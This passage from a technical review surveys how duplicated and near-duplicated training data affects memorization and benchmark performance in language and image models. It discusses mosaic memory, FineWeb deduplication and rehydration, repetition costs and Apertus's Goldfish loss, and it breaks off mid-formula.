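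How much an image model copies from its training data depends on repeated captions as well as repeated images. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small sets of images, some of them repeated. When a repeated image always had the same caption, more repetition generally led to more copying. When its copies had different captions, more repetition did not increase copying and could reduce it. They suggest that a specific caption works like a key to a particular image.

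Somepalli and colleagues also gave the deduplicated version 2.1 100,000 prompts written by ordinary users. About 1.2% of the resulting images closely resembled a training image. This rate is not comparable with OpenAI's result of zero, because the similarity threshold was looser and some of the matches were only simple textures. The search also covered only about 40% of the training images, so it could have missed other matches.

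### Images that occur only once

Deduplication cannot prevent a model from memorizing an image that was never duplicated. Carlini and colleagues tested for this in Imagen, Google's image generator, using the 500 training images least like any others. Imagen reproduced three of them, none of which had a duplicate. The same method recovered nothing from Stable Diffusion, a smaller model, even with 10,000 unusual images.

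Carlini and colleagues also trained models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures, before and after removing 5,275 near-duplicates. From about a million generated pictures each time, they recovered 1,280 training images before deduplication and 986 after it, only 23% fewer. Because the collection is so small, a model trains on each picture many times, even if the picture has no copies. They expected deduplication to work much better for models trained on large collections, where the images they recovered were far more likely to have many copies.

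## Near-copies that deduplication leaves in place

The methods that Lee and colleagues applied to C4 delete nearly identical documents and exact repeats of passages at least 50 tokens long. A repeated passage can escape both methods if a few of its words change each time and the pages around it differ. How much this matters depends on how much near-copies strengthen a model's memory of the original.

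In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) used copyright traps to test whether near-copies contribute to memorization. A trap is a unique sequence that an author hides in published work to find out later whether a developer trained a model on it. The model has to see a trap many times to memorize it, but deduplication can easily remove exact repeats. The researchers hid a different 100-token trap in each of 100 books and further trained CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the books. With ten exact copies of each trap, a membership test had an AUC of 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5. With one exact copy and nine near-copies, each with four tokens changed, the AUC fell only to 0.87. With a single copy alone, it was 0.59.

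Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, extended the experiment to other models and other kinds of edit, and worked out how much a near-copy contributes to memorization compared with an exact copy. "Mosaic memory" is their name for a model's ability to memorize a sequence by piecing it together from similar ones.

### How many exact copies a near-copy is worth

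The researchers had a language model write 200 sequences of 100 tokens each and planted about half of them, chosen at random, in books from Project Gutenberg. Each planted sequence appeared once in its original form and nine times as a near-copy. They then trained an existing model on the books, 8.8 million tokens in all, and measured how well a membership test distinguished the planted sequences from the others.

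They repeated the procedure with one exact copy of each sequence, then two, and so on up to ten, with no near-copies. This gave them a curve of AUC against the number of exact copies. From the curve they read off *m*, the number of exact copies that would produce the same AUC as the original and its nine near-copies. The value of one near-copy is:

value = (m − 1) / (10 − 1)

The formula subtracts one from both numbers because the original is always present. In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B and ten tokens changed per near-copy, the AUC fell between the scores for six and seven exact copies, giving an *m* of 6.36. The nine near-copies were therefore worth 5.36 exact copies, or about 0.60 each. The table gives averages over five runs.

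| Tokens changed in each near-copy | AUC | Value of one near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

Converting AUC into an equivalent number of exact copies matters because AUC levels off as copies accumulate. Changing five tokens loses only 6% of the AUC gained from nine extra copies, but 22% of their value when measured in equivalent exact copies. The drop from 0.90 to 0.87 in the 2024 experiment probably also corresponds to a larger loss on that measure.

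The study reports that a near-copy can add as much as 0.8 of what an exact copy adds, which matches its result for five changed tokens. Three other models, from Google, Microsoft and Meta, gave similar results. With ten changed tokens, a near-copy added 0.60 to 0.65 of what an exact copy adds, depending on the model, and with 50 it added 0.13 to 0.19. When the study included other kinds of edit, near-copies that differed from the original by a tenth of its tokens kept 60–80% of an exact copy's effect.

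Shilov and colleagues conclude that two near-copies, each with ten changes, increase memorization more than one exact copy does. They always planted nine near-copies at a time, so this conclusion assumes that near-copies add up in the same way in smaller groups.

The effect on extraction is harder to express as a number of exact copies. The researchers gave GPT-Neo 2.7B the first half of each sequence and scored its continuation from 0 to 1 by how closely it overlapped with the real one. The average was 0.31 after ten exact copies, 0.17 when nine of the ten copies each had ten tokens changed, and 0.06 after a single copy. Near-copies clearly brought the model's continuations closer to the original wording. But even with ten exact copies, the model continued only five of the 100 planted sequences word for word.

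### Inserted, missing and reordered words

Changing a token in a near-copy removes a piece of the original and interrupts the text around it. To study interruption alone, the researchers cut each sequence into pieces of 20 tokens and inserted one random token between adjacent pieces. Each of these near-copies was worth 0.83 of an exact copy. With ten random tokens in each gap, the value was still 0.70.

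Much of that comes from learning the pieces separately. When the researchers scattered the same 20-token pieces far apart in the training data, each set was worth 0.48. Only the remainder, 0.35 with one inserted token and 0.22 with ten, requires the model to connect pieces across a gap. They suggest that the model learns to ignore the inserted tokens, but did not test this explanation.

Deleting 20 tokens spread evenly through the sequence left a value of 0.38, even though no run of more than four tokens remained. Deleting the same number from the beginning or the end lowered the value less, because the remaining tokens formed one unbroken run. Memorization also depended on word order. When a tenth of all token pairs appeared in the wrong order, the value fell to about 0.53.

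### Wording matters more than meaning

In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues chose replacement tokens that fitted the surrounding text. With ten tokens replaced, the value was 0.65 for tokens that fitted and 0.54 for random ones. That difference is slightly smaller than the effect of changing five more tokens, so keeping the text sensible helps, but less than keeping the original words.

They also had three language models paraphrase the sequences and used the paraphrases as near-copies. A 100-token sequence contains 97 overlapping runs of four tokens, and the table shows how many of these the near-copies shared with the original.

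| Near-copies | Shared four-token runs | Value of one near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama 3 8B | 8 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral 7B | 16 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 29 | 0.34 |
| Originals with 25 random tokens | 33 | 0.29 |
| Originals with 15 random tokens | 53 | 0.43 |

Paraphrases added more to memorization when they shared more wording with the original. Even the best paraphrases added less than sequences in which 15 random tokens had damaged the meaning.

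However, shared wording does not explain everything. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared slightly fewer four-token runs with the originals than the versions with 25 random tokens did, yet they contributed more to memorization. Meaning may account for the difference, but the random tokens may also have interfered with learning, or a few almost unchanged paraphrases may have raised GPT-4o's average.

According to Imperial College London's announcement of the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), lightly modified text and reworded text both contribute nearly as much as exact copies. The paraphrase results do not support this claim for reworded text.

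### Why exact matching misses near-copies

If a near-copy of a 100-token passage has changes at tokens 20, 40, 60 and 80, the longest run it shares with the original is 20 tokens, so a search for repeats of at least 50 tokens misses it. Changes at tokens 34 and 67 alone would have the same effect.

Changes at random positions do not always break up the text as evenly as changes spread evenly through each trap. Shilov and colleagues compared the two in the 2024 experiment, and also measured the longest run of tokens that any two of the ten copies shared.

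| Tokens changed | AUC, random positions | Longest shared run | AUC, even spacing | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 91 | 0.90 | 91 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 80 | 0.89 | 73 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 61 | 0.86 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 42 | 0.83 | 22 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 26 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 14 | 0.65 | 6 |

With four randomly placed changes, the longest shared run averaged 61 tokens, so a 50-token search would often find at least one matching pair. With four evenly spaced changes, the average fell to 41 tokens, and the search would usually find none. The model memorized the traps almost equally well in both cases. An author can therefore help a trap survive deduplication by spacing the changes evenly, and someone trying to plant misinformation could do the same.

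Comparing whole documents by their shingles can miss near-copies in a similar way. If every tenth token of a passage changes, the two versions share no run of 13 tokens, so their resemblance measured with 13-token shingles is zero. Yet a near-copy with ten changes keeps most of its effect on memorization.

### Near-copies in the Pile and SlimPajama

Shilov and colleagues looked for natural near-copies in the four-fifths of the Pile still available after the removal of copyrighted material. They took 2,000 sequences of 100 tokens, each with 32 to about 1,000 exact copies. Almost 15% had a near-copy that differed by one token, and almost 30% had one that differed by at most four. For a tenth of the sequences, near-copies within four tokens outnumbered the exact copies.

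These figures are probably too low for the sampled sequences, because the researchers searched only among passages that occurred more than once. The figures may not apply to the many repeated passages with fewer than 32 copies.

Near-copies make the earlier studies of the Pile harder to interpret. Of two passages listed with 100 copies each, one may also have 200 near-copies that the count leaves out, while the other has none. This could be one reason why a copy count predicts so poorly whether a model will reproduce a particular passage. It could also lead the studies to overstate the effect of exact copies, if passages with more exact copies tend to have more near-copies too.

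In their 2026 study, Shilov and colleagues used SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its compilers started with the first version of RedPajama and deleted documents whose resemblance to another document was above 0.8, which helped shrink RedPajama by about half. More than 700,000 sequences of 100 tokens still occurred at least 1,000 times. The researchers chose 100 sequences with about 1,000 copies each and counted the passages within a given number of edits of each one, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one token. They scanned 5% of the corpus and used the results to estimate counts for the whole corpus.

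On average, each sequence had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. In the experiments, a near-copy with up to 14 edits contributed at least 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. If that holds for thousands of copies, the 4,000 near-copies would have at least the effect of 2,400 exact copies, more than twice the 1,000 exact copies counted.

Many of the near-copies came from templates. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, repeat almost the same text with a different name and a few different facts. Other near-copies were software licences that differed slightly in formatting, or book excerpts that matched almost word for word.

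The researchers then estimated that a search for 50-token repeats would remove most of the closest near-copies but leave about 2,500 per sequence within 20 edits and about 6,000 within 30. They counted a near-copy as removed only if it shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the chosen sequence. A search of the whole corpus would also remove near-copies that match one another, so fewer might remain.

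Natural near-copies may also be worth more than artificial ones. The researchers repeated their training experiment with 50 sequences from SlimPajama and their real near-copies. Those within ten edits were worth 0.71 of an exact copy, those with 21 to 30 edits were worth 0.67, and those with 41 to 50 were worth 0.32. Artificial near-copies with 25 changed tokens had been worth only 0.40. This is probably because people and templates tend to change words in one or two places, which leaves long stretches intact. Such edits are also more likely to leave a 50-token run that deduplication can find.

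A developer can search for shorter repeats, but even a 20-token search would leave thousands of near-copies that differ from the original by 20 to 50 edits, each with at least 0.2 times the effect of an exact copy on memorization. It would also cut many more passages out of the middle of documents, including ordinary phrases that the documents need to make sense.

### Completing passages after their removal

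Near-copies also help explain why models that Liu and colleagues retrained without the exact copies of certain passages could still complete about 40% of those passages. The experiment used 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Before the deletions, the smallest model completed 76,648 passages and the largest completed 175,813. The share that the models could still complete after the deletions was about the same for all four model sizes.

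The researchers picked a few of the surviving passages at random, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-copies of every one, within 20 edits of the original. Each passage was either close to other text in the corpus or the continuation of an obvious pattern, so the models did not seem to have generated any of them independently.

Deleting text that shared any five-token run with a passage changed both how many passages the model could still complete and which kinds. After exact deletion, these included famous quotations. After the stricter deletion, they were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A poster about the experiment, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Weren’t Explicitly Trained On*, shows that after exact deletion the model could still continue a passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and a list that began "Part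 I, Part II, Part III", but after the stricter deletion it could continue only the list.

To check whether any similar model could continue the surviving passages, Liu and colleagues gave them to GPT-2 XL, which had trained on different text. It completed a larger share of the surviving passages after strict deletion than after exact deletion. Researchers need a baseline like this before they treat a completion as memorization. *Train Once, Answer All*, which repeated the deletion experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, also notes that many of the passages the original model completed were licences and other standard text.

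In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues taught models new texts without showing them an intact copy. They used three recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a newspaper article and a Google blog post, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one variant, each token had a 50% chance of being replaced by a random one. After training on damaged versions of a post about how models split text into tokens, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word.

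Each version kept a different half of the tokens, so together they covered the whole text many times. When each version instead kept one unbroken piece of 25 tokens and filled the rest with random tokens, the models mostly failed to learn the text. Ordinary web pages are unlikely to include hundreds of versions of a text that each keep a different half of its tokens. But the result means that a developer who finds no long match for a text in the training data can't rule out that the model learned it there.

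### Translations and effective sample size

A translation shares almost no wording with its original, so none of these searches would match the two. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared gradients to examine whether models nonetheless treat texts with the same meaning as duplicates. A document's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that gives the direction training on that document would push the weights. Two gradients have a similarity of 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

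The researchers translated 1,000 English documents into Chinese, French and German. They also made versions with dropped words, swapped characters or unusual capital letters. In weaker models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English documents. These models responded mainly to surface features, such as the language. In stronger models, the gradients of originals and translations were more alike, and consistently more so than those of unrelated documents. The similarity grew as a model trained, and larger models reached a given level of similarity in fewer steps.

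Kazdan and colleagues conclude that semantic duplicates act more and more like exact ones. Their measurements support the direction of that change, but a translation can be much closer to its original than an unrelated document is and still be far from equivalent to a second copy.

A larger corpus also contains more documents with similar meanings. To measure this, researchers used a separate model to convert 192 million deduplicated documents from FineWeb-Edu into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other. They then measured how close each document's nearest neighbour was in samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents. Neighbours naturally get closer as a sample grows, and up to about a million documents they did so at a predictable rate. Beyond 10 million, they got closer much faster than predicted. In a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents,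 the acceleration began in samples about a tenth as large.

Some of these neighbours may be semantic duplicates, but others may be pages built from the same template, which the deduplicated corpora still contain in large numbers. An embedding alone cannot distinguish the two.

The paper combines both trends in a formula for effective sample size. Suppose a model trains on *n* documents drawn at random from *K* equally common meanings. Let *r* be the similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning, after subtracting what all gradients have in common. If the documents were independent, the random variation in their average gradient would be σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variation of one document's gradient. But each document has on average (*n* − 1)/*K* others with the same meaning, and these repeat part of its variation instead of cancelling it. The variation is therefore:

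(σ² / n) × (1 + r(n − 1)/K)

The effective sample size is the number of independent documents that would give the same variation:

effective sample size = n / (1 + r(n − 1)/K)

With 1,000 documents and 100 meanings, each document shares its meaning with about ten others. The documents are worth about 500 independent ones if *r* is 0.1, and only 91 if *r* is 1. The second figure is below 100 because random draws include some meanings more often than others. Both values of *r* are illustrative.

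The effective number of documents cannot exceed *K*/*r*, however many a developer adds. In the example, the limit is 1,000 when *r* is 0.1 and 100 when *r* is 1. A stronger model, with a higher *r*, would therefore exhaust the same corpus sooner.

Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools barely harmed the smallest models but made larger ones increasingly worse at predicting new text.

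Part of this is because the largest models trained on about ten times as much text as the smallest, so they went through the same pool about ten times as often. A formula based only on the amount of repetition still underestimated the damage in the largest run with the smallest pool, and the paper presents this as support for the idea that *r* grows with scale. But two exact copies have the same gradient in a model of any size, so a growing *r* cannot explain a result obtained with exact copies. The experiment is good evidence that repetition harms larger runs more, but much weaker evidence about translations.

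### How the two findings fit together

The two studies seem to disagree about meaning because they measured different things. Shilov and colleagues measured how much a near-copy raises the probability of one particular sequence of tokens, and found that memorization depends mostly on shared wording. Kazdan and colleagues measured how similar two documents' effects are across all the model's weights, and found that texts with the same meaning become increasingly redundant.

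A model can learn who opened a bridge and when from a French news report, though the report adds less if the model has already learned these facts from an English one. But training on the French report does little to make the model continue "The mayor opened" with the English report's exact words. Similarly, in the Hubble experiments, models could learn personal details from paraphrased biographies without seeing the same wording twice.

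Model size may also matter. The models in the memorization experiments had at most 2.7 billion parameters, and the gradient experiments suggest that weaker models respond mainly to surface features. Shilov and colleagues accept that larger models trained from scratch may memorize more through meaning.

It is still unclear which duplicates a developer should remove to train more efficiently. Shilov and colleagues suggest that removing more texts with similar wording may work better than removing texts with similar meanings. Kazdan and colleagues' results suggest that similar meanings matter more as models improve. Settling the question would require training large models on corpora deduplicated in each way, which neither group did.

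## FineWeb and its successors: why corpus builders keep some duplicates

Removing more duplicates does not always produce a better model. The compilers of FineWeb found this when they removed near-duplicates from all of their Common Crawl snapshots together. The builders of several later corpora deliberately keep or restore some repetition. They judge a corpus mainly by how well models trained on it do on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

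In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started with 96 snapshots, which held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. To compare deduplication methods, they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on random samples of 350 billion tokens and averaged the models' scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

### Deduplicating snapshots together or separately

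The researchers first deduplicated the snapshots from newest to oldest, removing pages that had a near-copy in a snapshot they had already processed. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall. Models trained on this data scored little better than models trained on data that had not been deduplicated, and far below models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier open web corpus. When the researchers instead deduplicated each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them matched the scores of those trained on RefinedWeb.

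To find out what had gone wrong, FineWeb's builders trained models on two parts of a snapshot from late 2013: the 31 billion tokens that had survived joint deduplication, and the 171 billion tokens that remained after the removed text was deduplicated on its own. Training on the removed text produced a better model. The surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

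A page from 2013 was kept only if no later snapshot held a near-copy. Good pages often stay online for years, so later snapshots usually held them too. If each of ten snapshots holds the same 900 good pages and a different 100 poor ones, poor pages make up 10% of all captures. Keeping one copy of each page leaves 900 good pages and 1,000 poor ones, which raises the poor share to 53%.

Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of duplicate documents. Removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100, roughly the number of snapshots, may do harm. They also tried four milder ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, and all four lowered the scores. Keeping one page per web address removed 71.5% of the tokens, and three ways of deleting repeated lines removed 78% to 85%.

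The result was different for the educational pages in FineWeb-Edu. A user called underspirit reported in *Most of the data is duplicated?*, a thread on the dataset's web page, that 75% of its documents were exact duplicates. The compilers replied that removing near-duplicates across snapshots left about 200 billion of its 1.3 trillion tokens and did not change a model's scores. FineWeb-Edu's quality filter had already removed many poor pages, so the harm in FineWeb may have come mostly from the poor pages that remained there, not from the loss of repetition.

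### Copy counts as a sign of quality

A corpus builder can use the number of copies of a page to estimate its quality if good pages tend to have more copies, but the most copied pages are often poor. *Zyda-2* (2024), which describes a corpus built from several others, examined the duplicates left in DCLM and FineWeb-Edu and found that large clusters usually contained repeated advertisements or licence templates. One cluster in DCLM held nearly a million documents, apparently advertisements, that had passed the corpus's quality filter.

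Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, measured how document quality varies with the size of a near-duplicate cluster. They removed near-duplicates across all snapshots for each language, but recorded how many documents each cluster had contained. They then calculated the share of documents that their quality filters removed at each cluster size. In French, the filters removed an above-average share of the pages with no copies and of the most copied 0.1%, and a smaller share of the pages in between. Most of the other languages they checked had the same U-shaped pattern, though the best cluster size depended on corpus size. Training models on documents from different ranges of cluster size gave similar results.

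### Rehydration

FineWeb2's compilers used this pattern to decide how often to repeat each document, a step they call rehydration. It works as follows:

1. Keep one document from each cluster of near-duplicates and record the cluster's size.
2. Apply the quality filters, then calculate the removal rate for the whole language and for each cluster size.
3. Give a weight of 10 to the cluster size with the lowest removal rate.
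4. Give a weight of 1 to every cluster size whose removal rate is above the overall rate.
5. Give the remaining cluster sizes weights between 1 and 10, by interpolation.
6. Repeat each document that passed the filters according to its weight.

If the interpolation is linear, the weight for cluster size *c* is:

w(c) = 1 + 9 × (R − r(c)) / (R − r_min)

Here *R* is the overall removal rate, *r*(*c*) is the rate for that cluster size, and *r*_min is the lowest rate for any size. Suppose the filters remove 40% of documents overall, 20% at the best cluster size and 30% at another. Documents at the best size get a weight of 10 and those at the other get 5.5.

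In tests on 350 billion tokens per language, rehydration generally raised benchmark scores, including in languages where deduplication alone had made little difference. The weights take little extra computation because the builders have to run the filters anyway.

TxT360, an earlier open corpus, used weights its builders chose by hand. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a language model trained with these weights. The table shows how much of the model's training mix came from English web documents in each group.

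| Copies found | Times repeated in training | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20.0% |
| 2–5 | 3 | 18.7% |
| 6–100 | 5 | 18.4% |
| 101–1,000 | 8 | 0.3% |
| Over 1,000 | 10 | 0.007% |

About two-thirds of the model's English web text therefore came from documents that had copies. Penedo and colleagues object that these weights repeat the most copied documents most, even though such documents tend to be of lower quality. They add that fixed ranges suit some corpora better than others, because smaller corpora have smaller clusters. Documents with more than 100 copies make up so little of the mix that their weights can hardly affect the benchmark scores, but those weights could still strongly affect whether the model memorizes the documents.

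### Recording copies without repeating them

Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in the *xGen-small Technical Report* that builders should not decide the amount of repetition during deduplication. When a corpus keeps some duplicates, its users cannot easily tell whether a good benchmark score comes from better filtering or from repeating common pages. For Salesforce's xGen-small models, they recorded the number of copies separately and used it as one of several quality signals when choosing training text. They also recorded how many snapshots and how many websites contained each document, because a page that stays online for ten years differs from one that ten sites copy on the same day.

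Their method also keeps several near-duplicates from each cluster, so that a developer who wants to repeat a document can use different versions of it. This probably reduces memorization less than one might expect, because a lightly edited copy still has most of an exact copy's effect on memorization.

A corpus builder can also count how many independent collections include a document. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) reasoned that a page is probably good if several teams with different filters kept it. They combined public corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, removed near-duplicates, and then selected only the documents that had appeared in at least two corpora. In Arabic, these documents contained 54 billion of the 178 billion deduplicated tokens.

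Models trained on the selected documents scored 4.5% higher than those trained on the best single corpus in Arabic and 5.5% higher in Turkish. In Hindi, the selected documents beat the best single corpus by 8.1%, but the full deduplicated mixture beat that corpus by 11.6%. Selecting by agreement between corpora also misses good pages that only one team found. ArabicWeb24, the best single Arabic corpus, kept 93.8% of its documents after deduplication against the others, so most of its good text had no match in them. The collections are also not fully independent. CulturaX incorporates a version of C4, so a page can appear in both because of a single decision to include it.

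### Choosing copied documents and repeating them

When a training run uses only part of a corpus, keeping duplicates makes copied documents more likely to be included and can make the model train on them several times. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* using DCLM, which still contained many near-duplicates because it had been deduplicated in separate portions. They selected 138 billion of its 3.8 trillion tokens in different ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

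| Selection | Average score on 22 tasks | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Random sample after removing near-duplicates | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Groups of duplicates kept or dropped as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| One copy of each document with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| One copy of each of the best documents, by classifier score and duplicate count | 46.1 | 46.0 |

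The random sample kept about 3.6% of the corpus. At that rate, the chance of a document being included is 3.6% if it has one copy, 31% if it has ten, and 97% if it has 100. The sample therefore favours copied documents but seldom repeats them, except for those with the most copies. Keeping whole groups of duplicates preserved the repetition of the full corpus, and the resulting model did no better than guessing on MMLU.

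In this experiment, the copy count was useful for choosing documents, but training on the copies did harm. Using the best documents up to four times was no better than using each once. With a much smaller pool, repeating the best documents up to five times was slightly better than spreading the training more evenly.

The disadvantage of removing near-duplicates also varied. A model trained on another team's deduplicated version of DCLM scored 43.6 on the 22 tasks, less than a point below one trained on the random sample. A larger model scored 53.3 after one pass over the deduplicated text and 55.0 after one pass over the random sample. After ten passes over a smaller selection, it scored 49.5 with the deduplicated text and 49.0 with the random sample.

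These results affect how to interpret the FineWeb experiments, because a small sample contains much less repetition than the full corpus. A page captured in all 96 snapshots occurs 96 times in the 20 trillion tokens left after each snapshot was deduplicated separately, but only 1.7 times on average in a random sample of 350 billion tokens. Penedo and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation. The tests are therefore good evidence that a corpus should favour pages with copies, but much weaker evidence that a model should train on 96 copies of one page.

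The share of near-duplicates grows with the corpus. A version of DCLM built from a small set of crawl files contained 33% near-duplicates, and one built from twenty times as many files contained 83%.

### How much compute repetition wastes

To measure the cost of repetition, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on deduplicated text from FineWeb-Edu. In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that the model saw once. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of documents that the model saw *R* times each. With *T* training tokens in total, the number of distinct tokens in the pool is:

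pool size = 0.1 × T / R

The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, of which about 690 million (10%) were repeated text. Those 690 million could be 345 million distinct tokens appearing twice each, or 230,000 appearing 3,000 times each.

The damage was greatest between these extremes. For the largest model, the fitted peak was at about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. Across the experiments, the worst repeat count raised the loss on new text by 1.0% to 4.2%. To express this as wasted compute, the researchers fitted a curve to models trained without repetition:

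L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

*L* is the loss and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The point on the curve with the same loss as a run with repeated data gives the compute that an unrepeated run would have needed. At its worst repeat count, the largest model did only as well as an unrepeated run with 67% of the compute. The curve is nearly flat there, so a third less compute raises the loss only from about 2.93 to 3.01. The 67% is an estimate because the curve was fitted to six models.

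If the model had learned nothing from the repeated tokens, the run should have performed like one with about 90% of the compute. It performed worse than that, which means the repetition also made the model worse at predicting other text.

With few repeats, the pool is large and varied, and a second copy of a document still teaches the model almost as much as a new document would. With thousands of repeats, the pool is so small that the model can memorize it using little of its capacity. Once the model assigns nearly every token in the pool a probability close to 1, further copies hardly change its weights. At intermediate counts, memorizing the pool takes more capacity, but each document recurs often enough to keep shifting the weights to fit details specific to that document.

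Chudnovsky and colleagues support this explanation with a much simpler model, a linear regression with some variables unobserved. Chance patterns in independent examples tend to cancel out, but all the copies of one example contain the same chance pattern, so the regression can fit it as if it were real. In simulations of this regression, an intermediate number of copies also did the most damage.

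Larger models reached their worst point with fewer repeats, about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. Extending the fitted trend to an 8-billion-parameter model gives about seven repeats, which is within the range of weights used in rehydration. However, that model is more than twenty times the size of any the researchers tested, and they caution against using the trend for exact predictions in very large models. Rehydration also selects documents for quality, which could offset some of the harm from repetition.

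### Current open models and corpora

The Allen Institute for AI deduplicated its earlier open corpus, *Dolma* (2024), in three steps. It removed 53.2% of documents because another had the same web address, then 14.9% of the remainder as exact duplicates, and then 18.7% of paragraphs as repeats. For *Olmo 3*, the institute also removed near-duplicates, then repeated the best pages, choosing them by estimated quality rather than by how many copies were on the web.

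After its main training run on 5.9 trillion tokens, Olmo 3 trained on another 100 billion tokens that combined its highest-quality pretraining text with material for particular tasks. A high-quality document could therefore appear again near the end of training, when copies had the most lasting effect in the Hubble experiments.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows Olmo 3's approach of dividing web text into twenty quality tiers with equal numbers of tokens. In one set of experiments, the developers trained only on the top few tiers and repeated them to reach a fixed number of tokens. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six, which take half as many repeats to reach the same total. This fits Chudnovsky and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate fewer repeats.

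Some builders still use copy counts. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, gives documents from larger clusters of duplicates higher weights but caps the weights of very large clusters, which tend to be spam or template text. It stores the weights alongside the documents, so developers can decide whether to use them.

### The effect on memorization

These schemes differ greatly in how often a model would see the same text. The table gives three invented examples in which the text passes the quality filters and the model trains on the whole corpus once.

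| Method | Page with no copies | Page captured once in each of 60 snapshots | Advertisement captured 200,000 times across 60 snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 1 | 60 | 200,000 |
| Separate deduplication, as in FineWeb | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Joint deduplication | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TxT360's weights | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Rehydration, with the pattern found in French | 1 | up to 10 | 1 |

With rehydration, a model trains on far fewer copies of the advertisement than it would with FineWeb, and on fewer copies of the page found in every snapshot. But it can train on ten times as many copies of a moderately copied page as it would with joint deduplication, and Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that this could make it generate the page's text far more than ten times as often.

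A model can be trained on a passage more times than its weight indicates, because deduplication leaves some near-copies in separate clusters and rehydration gives each cluster its own weight. If four versions of a news agency report survive and each gets a weight of 10, the model is trained on the paragraphs they share 40 times. Widely reprinted text is the most likely to have several surviving versions, and these rules also tend to repeat it.

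None of the experiments on these schemes measured how much text the models memorized. The FineWeb and FineWeb2 teams, Fang and colleagues, and Alrashed and Orabona compared benchmark scores, while Chudnovsky and colleagues measured loss on new text. Fang and colleagues note that training on each document only once may prevent memorization, but say they study only how repetition affects performance. They found that ten passes over DCLM, with training suitably adjusted, gave better benchmark scores than one pass over a corpus ten times as large. Such a run shows the model every document ten times, even those that nobody had copied.

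A developer can get some of the benefit of copy counts without repeating any documents. The best selection in Fang and colleagues' main experiment used each document once, and so did Alrashed and Orabona's selections in Arabic and Turkish. This works only when a corpus has more good text than the developer needs. Fang and colleagues chose less than 4% of DCLM, but a long training run may need more good text than the web can supply without repetition.

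## Apertus: limiting memorization of copies that remain

Deduplication misses many near-copies, and corpus builders keep other copies on purpose. Developers can also try to stop a model from memorizing the copies that remain in its training data. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS did this on a large scale with Apertus, a family of open models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. Much of the text came from overlapping selections of Common Crawl pages, so the same page could recur several times.

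To limit verbatim recall, Apertus's developers used a version of the Goldfish loss, a training method. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) had tested the method on smaller models. The Swiss AI Initiative, which develops Apertus, released version 1.5 in October 2026 and still lists preventing memorization among the project's features. The measurements below come from the 2025 models.

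### Leaving tokens out of the loss

In ordinary training, every token in a document contributes to the loss. The Goldfish loss leaves some of them out:

L = −(1 / |G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

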